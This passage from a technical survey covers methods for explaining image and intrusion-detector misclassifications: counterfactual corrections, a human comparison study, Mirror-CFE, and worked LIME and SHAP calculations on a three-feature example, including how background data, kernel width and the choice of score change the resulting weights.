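Many researchers have tried to solve the problem by requiring plausibility, meaning that the changed input should resemble inputs in the data. The simplest way is to return a real example, and early methods searched the dataset for the nearest record that the classifier put in a different class. Such a record is realistic by definition, but it may be far from the original if the dataset has no similar case. Other methods create a new input and penalise its distance from the nearest training record. Delaney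 and colleagues cite research showing that, without such restrictions, up to 30% of explanations in some domains can fall outside the range of the data.

Several methods for images use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress inputs into a short code and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on real images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error is a measure of how implausible an image is. CEM-PN, one of these methods, includes this error in the function that it minimises. VLK also pulls the image towards a prototype of the target class, which it computes by averaging the codes of the five nearest examples. Revise does not search among pixels at all. It searches for a code *z′* that minimises

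loss(f(G(z′)), target) + λ · |G(z′) − x₀|

where *G* is the part of the network that turns codes into images. Every candidate is then an image that the generative model can produce.

Plausibility alone does not distinguish an explanation from an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, an explanation method that also searches among codes, with an attack that looks for "natural" adversarial examples. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and may change every feature. On the income and bail data, the rank correlation between their changes ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. A realistic input can still fool a classifier, and Freiesleben thinks the dangerous inputs are realistic ones that the classifier has never seen.

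### How people correct the same errors

In 2022, Delaney and colleagues tested whether these methods make the kind of correction a person would make. They trained one image classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and another on five categories from QuickDraw, a collection of sketches people drew in 20 seconds. The classifiers were 98.9% and 97.0% accurate, respectively. The researchers randomly selected 50 misclassified digits and 30 misclassified sketches.

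Participants saw each image with its wrong label and its true one, such as a 5 that the program had labeled a 3. They then drew or erased pixels to help the program label it correctly. Forty-two people edited the digits, half of them with instructions to make the smallest possible changes, and five people edited the sketches. Four algorithms corrected the same images: CEM-PN, VLK, Revise, and Min-Edit, which is the method of Wachter and colleagues.

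People made much larger changes to the digits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did, even when asked to change as little as possible, although the people trying to do so made smaller edits than the other group. Only Revise made changes of a similar size to people's. People also changed different things from the algorithms. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while three of the algorithms altered a few pixels almost invisibly and Revise found no correction.

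The researchers also measured how well the corrected images represented the true class. The table gives three of their results for the digits; higher values are better in every column.

| Who or what made the correction | Confidence in the true class | Closeness to neighbouring data | Value as training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.04 | 42.7 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.04 | 43.2 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.08 | 49.3 |
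| Revise | 0.33 | 0.32 | 45.8 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.06 | 50.1 |

Delaney and colleagues measured confidence by running the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. The last column gives the performance of a simple classifier trained only on the 50 corrected images, relative to one trained on 50 typical digits. People did best on confidence by a wide margin, but VLK's images were almost as good as theirs for training, and Revise scored far higher on closeness to neighbouring data. People also came first on both datasets on a further measure, similarity to typical images of the true class as the classifier represents them.

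Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for a minimal difference in meaningful features instead of pixels, which agrees with Browne and Swift's argument. The evidence is fairly strong for digits but weak for sketches, where only five people took part. All participants were computer science students at one university. The researchers also averaged everyone's edits of an image before comparing them with the algorithms, so the "human" corrections are composites that no participant drew. Averaging can't explain why the human changes were larger, because the average of several edits is never further from the original than those edits are on average. Its effect on the other measures is harder to predict.

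A more basic limit of the comparison is that the editing tool, as the paper describes it, could not run the classifier on an edited image, so participants had no way to find the decision boundary. They drew what they thought was missing from the image. Their corrections are a good standard for plausibility, but they may not show why the classifier failed. For example, a participant might add rotor blades to a helicopter that the classifier misread because of a few stray pixels.

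### Corrections built from the classifier's own features

Two image methods from 2025 try to make corrections meaningful by working with the features that the classifier itself computes. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, introduce Mirror-CFE, which starts from the list of numbers, *z₀*, that the classifier's last internal layer computes for an image. The class scores are linear in these numbers, so the boundary between two classes is flat and can serve as a mirror. The method moves from *z₀* towards its reflection:

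z(k) = z₀ − 2k · (w · z₀ + b) / ‖w‖² · w

Here *w* and *b* are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. At *k* = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at *k* = 1 the confidences of the two classes have swapped. With more than two classes, the method needs an extra search to find the reflection. The step to the boundary is the same as DeepFool's, but it changes internal features instead of pixels. A second network, the decoder, learns to turn each point along the way into an image.

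The adversarial problem came back when Chowdhury and colleagues trained the decoder to keep its images close to the original. The decoder learned to add invisible noise that changed the class. They then required it to preserve relative distances instead. If a point in the internal feature space is twice as far from a real example of the target class as from the original, its decoded image should also be about twice as far from that example as from the original, measured in pixels.

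To detect adversarial results, Chowdhury and colleagues blur each corrected image and check whether the classifier still gives the target class, since blurring should destroy invisible noise. On handwritten digits, blurring reduced the success rates of two competing methods from 100% to 79% and 61%, but Mirror-CFE's only to 99%. However, the test misses some adversarial changes. On blood-cell images, a standard attack still succeeded 99% of the time after blurring. The first Mirror-CFE images to cross the boundary also passed the test for clothes and blood cells, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe two of their three clothing examples and their blood-cell example as adversarial. Clearer changes appeared further beyond the boundary, so in these cases the smallest correction was not the most informative.

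Mirror-CFE changes a misclassified image from the predicted class towards the true one. In one example, the classifier had classified a 4 as a 9. At a *k* of nearly 0.8, the top of the digit bent upwards and the confidence in "4" rose sharply. In another, it had classified a checked coat as a shirt, and the correction removed the checks. Many shirts in that dataset are checked, so the checks plausibly caused the error, which a developer could test. The paper does not report how often corrections of errors are this clear.

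Zhang and colleagues, whose albatross example showed the limits of attribution maps, replace parts of the misclassified image's internal representation with parts from correctly classified images. The classifier represents an image as a grid of features. Their method dampens the area around each position in turn and records how much the prediction drops, which roughly approximates the Shapley values that SHAP uses. It then replaces the features at the position that contributes most with similar ones from 20 correctly classified images, choosing those that also raise the probability of the true class. It repeats this until the classifier gives the right answer or 100 attempts have failed.

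The explanation consists of two maps, one showing the regions that supported the wrong class and the other showing those that led to the right class. When the classifier mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner, the first map marked the head and the second marked the feet. The replacement features come from real images, which makes arbitrary noise less likely. But the method never produces a corrected picture, and a wren's feature grid with another bird's features in it may not correspond to any possible image. Zhang and colleagues did not test the maps on users, but they did test how quickly the classifier's confidence returns when a blurred image is restored in the order a map suggests. On bird images, their method scored highest with one classifier (43.0, against 41.3 for the next best), but with another it scored 34.3, below the attribution method FG-CAM (39.3).

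### What a meaningless correction reveals

Even a correction that means nothing to people shows where the classifier's decision boundary lies. If changing a few pixels changes the label from "mushroom" to "helicopter", the boundary is close to the image. Freiesleben cites 2019 research finding that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the class well in the training data but people do not use. On this view, the classifier has learned something real but fragile. Freiesleben therefore doubts that better distance measures alone will solve the problem. An adversarial image often looks identical to the original, so any measure that matches human judgement would also rate the change as small.

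A developer can treat such a correction as a warning, but not yet as an explanation of the error. Running the same search on correctly classified inputs would help. If equally tiny changes flip those decisions too, the classifier is fragile in general, and its fragility does not explain why it failed on this input and not on the others. If only the misclassified inputs lie so close to the boundary, the errors may simply be close decisions.

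Requiring plausibility can hide this warning. A generative model limits the search to images that look real, so it may miss an invisible correction and return a helicopter with clear rotor blades. The classifier would label both images as helicopters, but the realistic one suggests that clear blades were necessary when changing a few pixels would have been enough. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise earlier methods on similar grounds, because their separate encoders and generators need not reflect how the classifier decides. Mirror-CFE reduces the problem by using the classifier's own features, but its decoder also learns from real images to make its output look realistic.

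An unrestricted search reflects the model more faithfully, while restricting the search to realistic inputs keeps the correction closer to the data. A developer can run both searches and compare how far each correction is from the original input. If the nearest correction is invisible but the nearest realistic one is large, the classifier depends on patterns that people do not see, and reporting only the realistic correction would be misleading. If the two corrections are about the same size and change the same features, there is much less reason to dismiss the correction as an adversarial perturbation.

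## How LIME and SHAP assign weights to features

Like counterfactual methods, LIME and SHAP run the classifier on changed versions of a misclassified input. They use the resulting changes in the score to compute one weight per feature, rather than to find a version that gets a different decision.

An example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues is small enough to work out by hand. A detector reads three features, each either 0 or 1, and computes

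score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The classifier raises an alarm if a connection's score is 1 or more. A feature value of 0 means that the feature is absent. Suppose a harmless connection has the features (1, 1, 1). Its score is 22, so the classifier raises a false alarm.

A₁ and A₂ each add 1 on their own. A₃ adds nothing on its own, but adds 10 if one of the other two is present and 20 if both are. A₃ therefore has no single correct share of the 22, and LIME and SHAP are two ways of assigning it one.

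### LIME fits a linear model around the input

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, first represents the input as a list of ones and zeros, *x′*, that people can interpret. Each entry stands for a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image. LIME then sets random entries to 0, which deletes those words or greys out those patches, and records the classifier's score *f(z)* for each changed input *z*. Finally, it fits a linear model *g* to these scores, giving the most weight to the changed inputs closest to the original, and uses the coefficients of *g* as the explanation.

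Formally, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *z′* is the list of ones and zeros for *z*. The weight πₓ(*z*) comes from a formula called the kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

*D* is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls as *z* moves away from *x*. The term Ω(*g*) penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model with more than *K* non-zero coefficients, where *K* is the number of features a reader can be expected to take in. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model with only those features.

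The detector has only eight possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them. If *D*² is the number of features that differ from (1, 1, 1), a very wide kernel gives all eight inputs practically the same weight. The best linear fit is then

g = −5 + 6A₁ + 6A₂ + 10A₃

With a very narrow kernel, only the original input and its three neighbours with one feature removed still matter. The fit becomes

g = −20 + 11A₁ + 11A₂ + 20A₃

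| Input | True score | Wide kernel | Narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −5 | −20 |

The narrow fit exactly matches the score at the input and its neighbours. Its weights are the drops in score when one feature is removed: 22 − 11 for A₁ and for A₂, and 22 − 2 for A₃. The wide fit averages over situations in which other features are missing too, where A₃ adds less to the score. It also predicts a score of 5 at (0, 0, 1), which means the alarm would stay on if A₁ and A₂ were both absent. The true score there is 0, so the alarm would turn off.

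Between these extremes, the weights are 1 + 10*p* for A₁ and A₂ and 20*p* for A₃, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) rises from 0.5 for a very wide kernel to 1 for a very narrow one. The prediction at (0, 0, 1) falls below the alarm level when σ is less than about 0.59. But any narrowing of the kernel makes the fit predict a score below 1 at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), where the detector raises the alarm. No kernel width reproduces all eight decisions, because LIME fits the score without using the threshold.

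The limit *K* on the number of features can also remove a lot of information from the explanation. With a wide kernel and *K* = 1, LIME would report only A₃, with a weight of 10. A developer would not learn that A₃ raises the score only together with A₁ or A₂.

A linear model whose inputs are ones and zeros, marking whether each part of the input is present, can fail to capture some of a classifier's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". A list of image patches can't explain that label, because the tone doesn't come from any particular patch.

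### How LIME handles numbers in tables

Connection records contain numbers such as durations, which are not simply present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed how the standard LIME program handles them. By default, the program divides each numeric feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. A feature counts as present in a sample if its value lies in the same range as in the original input. For the monitoring check, LIME would therefore assign a weight to "duration in the lowest quarter" rather than to a duration of zero seconds.

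LIME draws 5,000 samples by default. For each sample, it picks one range per feature at random and then a value within that range. Two connections whose features all lie in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random variation between samples, even if the detector gives them different scores. LIME's weights therefore don't necessarily add up to the input's score.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear score, LIME gives each feature a weight equal to its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average sampled value in the input's own range and the average over the other ranges. This makes sense for a value in the highest or lowest range, but a value in the middle range can get a weight near zero however much the score depends on the feature. In one of their experiments, changing the number of ranges from four to five brought the weights of all ten features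 of a linear model close to zero.

They give the default kernel width for *d* features as √(0.75*d*) in their version of the kernel, which corresponds to a σ of about 2.1 for three features. With that width, the fit to the false alarm's eight inputs would have weights of about 6.6, 6.6 and 11.1, much closer to the wide fit than to the narrow one. The "local" in LIME's name can therefore be misleading, since the default explanation depends heavily on inputs that differ from the original in several features.

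A very narrow kernel can shrink the coefficients, because the program uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. The penalty hardly matters at the default width, but a narrow kernel gives the neighbouring inputs so little weight that the penalty can outweigh them. The values 11, 11 and 20 assume a fit without this penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that changing the width can reverse the sign of a weight, so the same feature can appear to count towards the wrong class at one width and against it at another.

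### SHAP averages over joining orders

SHAP assigns weights using a rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants when the value of each one's contribution depends on who else takes part. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the model's score as the proceeds.

The calculation starts with all features absent and adds them one at a time until the input is complete. Each feature gets credit for the change in score when it joins. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For the false alarm there are six:

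| Joining order | Change from A₁ | Change from A₂ | Change from A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 6 | 10 |

In the first row, A₁ raises the score from 0 to 1, A₂ raises it to 2, and A₃ raises it to 22. In the last two rows, A₃ joins first and adds nothing, so A₁ and A₂ get the credit for its interactions. Averaging splits the value of each interaction equally between the two features that produce it. A₃ takes part in two interactions worth 10 each and gets half of each. A₁ and A₂ each take part in one, so each gets half of that interaction plus the 1 it adds on its own.

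The usual formula groups the orders by which features have already joined. For feature *i* out of *d* features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The value function *v* gives the score when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For A₃, the share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for {A₁} and {A₂}, and 1/3 for {A₁, A₂}. Adding A₃ to these sets changes the score by 0, 10, 10 and 20 respectively, so the weighted sum is again 10.

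Lundberg and Lee proved in 2017 that SHAP's weights are the only additive weights that have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the weights and a constant add up to the model's score for the input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a weight of zero. Consistency means that if a feature raises the score at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its weight is not lower in the second model.

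The proof strongly supports the averaging rule, but it assumes that the value function has already been chosen. A developer still has to decide what the score is when some features are "absent", since most classifiers can't process a record with missing values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential choice in this family of methods.

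### Background data

SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from background data, a set of reference inputs that often comes from the training data. To compute *v(S)*, it keeps the features in *S* as they are in the input, takes the others from a background record, and runs the classifier. It repeats this for all *n* background records and averages the scores:

v(S) = (1/n) Σ f(features in S from x, the others from background record b)

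With no features present, *v* is the average score of the background data, and with all of them present it is the score of the input. The weights therefore always satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average score of the background data

A positive sum means that the connection looks more like an attack to the detector than the average background record does. In the false alarm, the only background record is (0, 0, 0), whose score is 0, so the weights add up to the full 22. Other background data give different weights for the same alarm:

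| Background data | Average score | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally often | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 22 |

If A₃ is 1 in every background record, it doesn't set this connection apart, so it gets no weight. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with the score *x₁x₂* and the input (1, 1). Their path-based method gives each feature 1/2 when the reference point is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to *x₂* when it is (1, 0). They conclude that both answers are valid, but for different comparisons.

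A developer can therefore choose background data that help explain a particular error. If the data consist of harmless connections that the detector classified correctly, the weights show which features raised the misclassified connection's score above theirs. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant, Counterfactual SHAP, that uses counterfactual versions of the input as background data. For the false alarm, the nearest input that raises no alarm is (0, 0, 1), so this variant would give the weights 11, 11 and 0.

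For a linear score, each SHAP weight is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average in the background data. This holds if the features are independent or the background data fill the gaps as described. LIME gives a similar result, but it uses only the range that contains the feature's value instead of the exact value.

Some data need a more specialised replacement for absent values. *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification* (Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) applied LIME and SHAP to a neural network that identifies radioactive materials by the energies of their gamma rays. Counts at different energies can differ by orders of magnitude, so replacing part of a measurement with the measurement's overall average could create a signal that never occurs in nature. The researchers compared several replacements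 on 20,000 random combinations of hidden regions. The network's scores varied least when each hidden region was filled with the same region of the average natural background, scaled to the measurement.

### Kernel SHAP

Computing Shapley values exactly requires *v* for every subset of the features. Three features have eight subsets, but the 41 features of the connection records in the dataset that preceded NSL-KDD have about 2.2 trillion. Software can instead estimate the values by averaging over a random sample of joining orders. Lundberg and Lee also found a more efficient method, Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model as LIME does.

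Kernel SHAP switches features off, computes the scores and fits a weighted linear model to them. It differs from LIME in leaving out the complexity penalty and using a particular kernel. If *k* of the *d* features are present, the weight is

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *d*. The formula gives an infinite weight when all features are present or all are absent. The software treats these two cases as fixed conditions, so the fitted model must equal the score of the input at one end and the average background score at the other. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every subset. With a random sample of subsets, they are estimates.

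In the false alarm, the six remaining subsets all have a weight of 1/3. The fit is

g = 0 + 6A₁ + 6A₂ + 10A₃

These weights are the same as those of LIME's wide fit, but the intercept is different. Kernel SHAP's model gives the correct scores of 22 at (1, 1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0, 0), where LIME's gives 17 and −5. At (0, 0, 1), where the true score is 0, Kernel SHAP's model predicts 10 and LIME's predicts 5. The Shapley values of only some features do not generally add up to the score that the classifier would compute with those features alone.

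The two sets of weights agree here because the detector's features interact only in pairs. The coefficients of an unweighted fit are Banzhaf values, which give equal weight to every set of features that can precede a given feature, while Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which the features can be added. Both methods assign each feature half of a two-feature interaction. If the score also contained the term 12A₁A₂A₃, SHAP would add 4 to the weight of each of these three features, and the unweighted fit would add 3.

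With more features, the kernels differ greatly. LIME gives an input less weight the more features it is missing. Kernel SHAP gives high weights to inputs with nearly all features present or nearly all absent, and very low weights to those in between. With 41 features, an input with one feature present or one absent has a weight of 1/41, while an input with 20 present has a weight of less than a trillionth. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, compared the two kernels on a decision tree that used ten features. Some features that raised the score according to one kernel lowered it according to the other.

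Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME's kernel is an arbitrary choice, whereas SHAP's follows from stated properties. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing up a score, since only SHAP guarantees that the weights add up. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to know the effect of changing one feature of the misclassified connection. In the false alarm, the narrow LIME fit gives these effects exactly, as 11, 11 and 20, and the Shapley values do not.

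### Absent features when features are correlated

Replacing features with background values can produce records that never occur. A record might combine a duration of zero seconds from the misclassified connection with a large amount of transferred data from a background record. Researchers call this treatment of absent features marginal, because the replacement values do not depend on the features that are present. The alternative is a conditional value function:

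v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have the values they have in x ]

This is the expected score among inputs that share the known values. Averaging over these inputs avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is hard to estimate.

Suppose that all three features of the alarm are 1 in half of the background records and 0 in the other half. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 22 and the average score is 11, so the weights must add up to 11. The marginal weights are 3, 3 and 5, half of the original ones, because half of the background records are identical to the input. The conditional weights are 3.67 for every feature. Knowing any one feature reveals the other two, so the first feature added raises the expected score from 11 to 22 and the other two add nothing.

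If the records also contained a fourth feature that always had the same value as the others but the detector ignored it, its marginal weight would be 0. Its conditional weight would be 2.75, the same as for the three features the detector uses.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional version, but assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable, which turns it into the marginal version. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the marginal version is the right definition rather than an approximation, and warns against replacing it with better estimates of the conditional version. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, and rejects the conditional version whenever features are correlated.

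In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between conditional and marginal weights depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a substantial conditional weight because it is correlated with the inputs. In another experiment, they generated drug responses from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict them. Ranking the genes by conditional weight recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal weight, because conditional weights spread credit among correlated genes, including some that the model had left out.

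For a model of loan defaults, the marginal version did better. When Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by weight and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values, the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is less informative than it looks because the model's log-odds are linear in the features. A feature's marginal weight is then by definition the change in log-odds from setting it to its average, so no other ranking could do better on this test.

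The gene and loan examples nevertheless support choosing the version that fits the developer's question. The marginal version suits a developer who wants to know why this detector misclassified this connection, because that question is about the model, and the developer should not have to investigate a feature that the detector never uses. The conditional version can help when a developer has removed a feature but suspects that the model reconstructs it from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers therefore consider it an advantage that features without a direct effect can receive weight.

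The marginal version is also the more common one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, still describe it as widely used, calling it "interventional". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the name "marginal" to avoid ambiguity. Software does not always make clear which version it uses. Sarpong and Commey report that TreeSHAP, a fast and exact method for models made of decision trees, offers both a marginal version and one that approximates the conditional version. They note that the two versions give different weights when features are correlated. Two developers can therefore report different SHAP values for the same misclassification even if neither has made a mistake.

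LIME has the same problem. Its standard implementation for tabular data samples each feature independently, so it runs the classifier on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

### Which score to explain

Both methods explain a single number, and a classifier usually produces several. Even with two classes, a developer has to choose a scale. Suppose the detector converted its score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)) and raised the alarm at 0.5 or more. It would make the same decisions as before, but the Shapley values for the false alarm would be about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26 instead of 6, 6 and 10. A₃ would no longer stand out, because a score of 11 already gives a probability close to 1 and raising the score to 22 hardly increases it.

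With two classes, explaining the true class as well as the predicted one adds no information. The probability of "normal" is 1 minus the probability of "attack", so each weight has the same size and the opposite sign.

With more classes, the explanations can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with an image of an acoustic guitar that a neural network misclassified as an electric guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, but both kinds of guitar have one, so it may support "acoustic guitar" just as much.

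A developer can check this by explaining the difference between the two scores. Suppose that the three-feature detector had a separate score for each class and chose the class with the higher one. The score for "attack" is the same as before, and the score for "normal" is 5 + 12A₃. The connection (1, 1, 1) then gets 22 for "attack" and 17 for "normal", so the detector still misclassifies it. With (0, 0, 0) as background data, the Shapley values are:

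| Score explained | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class ("attack") | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| True class ("normal") | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| "Attack" minus "normal" | 6 | 6 | −2 |

A₃ has the largest weight of any feature for the wrong class, "attack", but an even larger weight for the true class, "normal". A developer who looked only at the explanation for "attack" would mainly attribute the error to A₃, although on average A₃ pushes the prediction towards "normal".

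A₃'s Shapley value averages its effects across combinations of the other features. When A₁ and A₂ are both absent, A₃ lowers the difference by 12, but when both are present, as in the misclassified connection, it raises the difference by 8. A LIME fit with a narrow kernel reflects the second case, giving A₁, A₂ and A₃ weights of 11, 11 and 8. A₃'s LIME weight changes from negative to positive when the kernel width falls below about 1.57. A developer therefore can't tell what A₃ does in this particular connection from the Shapley value of the difference alone.

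The weights for the difference between two classes' outputs equal the differences between the weights for each class. This holds for SHAP because Shapley values are linear in the value function, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove the same for LIME, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the penalty. The developer should use the same samples and the same selected features for both classes. If LIME picks the ten most important features separately for each class, a feature may be missing from one list, which would make the subtraction wrong.

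Bandstra and colleagues also use the same random samples for both classes, but combine the explanations differently. They remove from the second class's weights the part proportional to the first class's weights, then reverse the sign of the remainder. In the example, this gives about 4.2, 4.2 and −5.0. The resulting weights emphasise what distinguishes two similar explanations, but no longer add up to the change in the difference between the scores.

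Many neural networks compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "attack" can therefore rise just because the logit for a third class falls. The difference between the logits for "attack" and "normal" does not depend on any third class. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses this property to explain why a model predicted one class rather than another. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers and attributes the difference to visual concepts instead of individual pixels.

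For a misclassification, the best output to explain is usually the difference between the logits of the wrong class and the true class, because its sign determines which of the two ranks higher. Computing this difference requires knowing the true class, which an analyst may not know, unlike a developer with labelled data. The difference also leaves out the other classes, so a change that ranks "normal" above "attack" could still leave "probing" above both.

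## What the three methods say about the same error

The three-feature detector gives the harmless connection (1, 1, 1) a score of 22 and raises an alarm, because the threshold is 1. SHAP gives A₃ a weight of 10 and the other two features 6 each. LIME also ranks A₃ first, whatever the kernel width. A developer who read either explanation would probably start with A₃. But removing A₃ only lowers the score to 2, and removing A₁ or A₂ as well still leaves a score of 1, so the alarm stays on. The alarm stops only when A₁ and A₂ are both absent, whether or not A₃ is present.

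Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who devised this example, define a counterfactual explanation as an irreducible set of features that would change the decision if each were set to a reference value, here 0. The false alarm has only one such set, A₁ and A₂ together.

The weights and the correction are both right about the detector. A₃ adds up to 20 points to the score, but only when A₁ or A₂ has already brought it to the alarm level. The weights describe the score and the correction describes the decision, so how far they disagree depends on the threshold:

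| Alarm threshold | Removals that clear the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| 5 | A₃ alone, or A₁ and A₂ together |
| 15 | Any one feature |

SHAP's weights for the score are 6, 6 and 10 in every row. The feature with the largest weight cannot clear the alarm at a threshold of 1, but at 5 it is the only feature that can clear it alone. A developer considering a higher threshold may therefore learn more from the weights than from the correction at the current threshold.

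### Equal weights can hide different corrections

A developer can also compute Shapley values for the decision itself, counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0. A₁ and A₂ then get 0.5 each, and A₃ correctly gets 0 because it has no effect on the decision. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same weights for two detectors that need different corrections.

One of them computes the score A₁A₂, so it raises an alarm only if both features are present, and removing either one clears it. The other computes

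score = A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃

It raises an alarm if all three features are present, or if A₁ or A₂ is the only one present. Removing any single feature from (1, 1, 1) clears the alarm, including A₃, which has a weight of zero. The table also lists the weights LIME would give to explain the decision, in the order A₁, A₂, A₃.

| The alarm goes off if | SHAP | LIME, very wide kernel | LIME, very narrow kernel | Removals that clear it |
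|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁ and A₂ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | A₁ alone, or A₂ alone |
| All three are present, or only A₁, or only A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | 1, 1, 1 | Any one feature |

In the last row, A₃ turns the alarm on in two of the six joining orders, turns it off in two and has no effect in the other two. Its average effect is therefore zero, although A₃ is as decisive as the other features in the actual connection. Fernández-Loría and colleagues question why an average over joining orders should be relevant to a particular decision.

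A very narrow LIME kernel avoids this problem because each weight approaches the effect of removing that feature alone. If all three weights are zero, no single removal clears the alarm, but the weights don't show which combination would. At LIME's default width, A₁ and A₂ get about 0.44 each if either feature is enough for an alarm and 0.56 each if both are necessary. Few readers would guess from such a small difference that clearing the alarm takes removing both features in the first case and only one in the second.

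Other researchers have found more extreme examples. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no irreducible set of changes. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs a classifier with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, in which only the irrelevant one has a nonzero Shapley value. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading weights under certain model structures among the known limitations of Shapley-based methods.

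However, "irrelevant" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose a detector with two features raises an alarm for every input except (0, 1), and the connection is (1, 1). Removing A₁ clears the alarm, so A₂ is irrelevant by this definition. With (0, 0) as background data, SHAP gives A₁ a weight of 0.5 and A₂ a weight of −0.5. The negative weight reflects a real effect, because without A₁ the alarm stays off only if A₂ is present. A developer who removed both features would still get an alarm. These examples are constructed, and only tests over whole datasets can show how often such conflicts occur.

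*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes a score computed from the corrections themselves. The method lists the irreducible sets, counts the changed inputs that each set covers, and credits a feature according to how many of these inputs become impossible when that feature stays fixed. This gives all three features of the detector in the last row 1/3, so A₃ no longer looks unimportant. But the other two detectors still both get 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so one number per feature is not enough to show whether two changes are alternatives or have to happen together.

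### Why the methods differ even for a linear score

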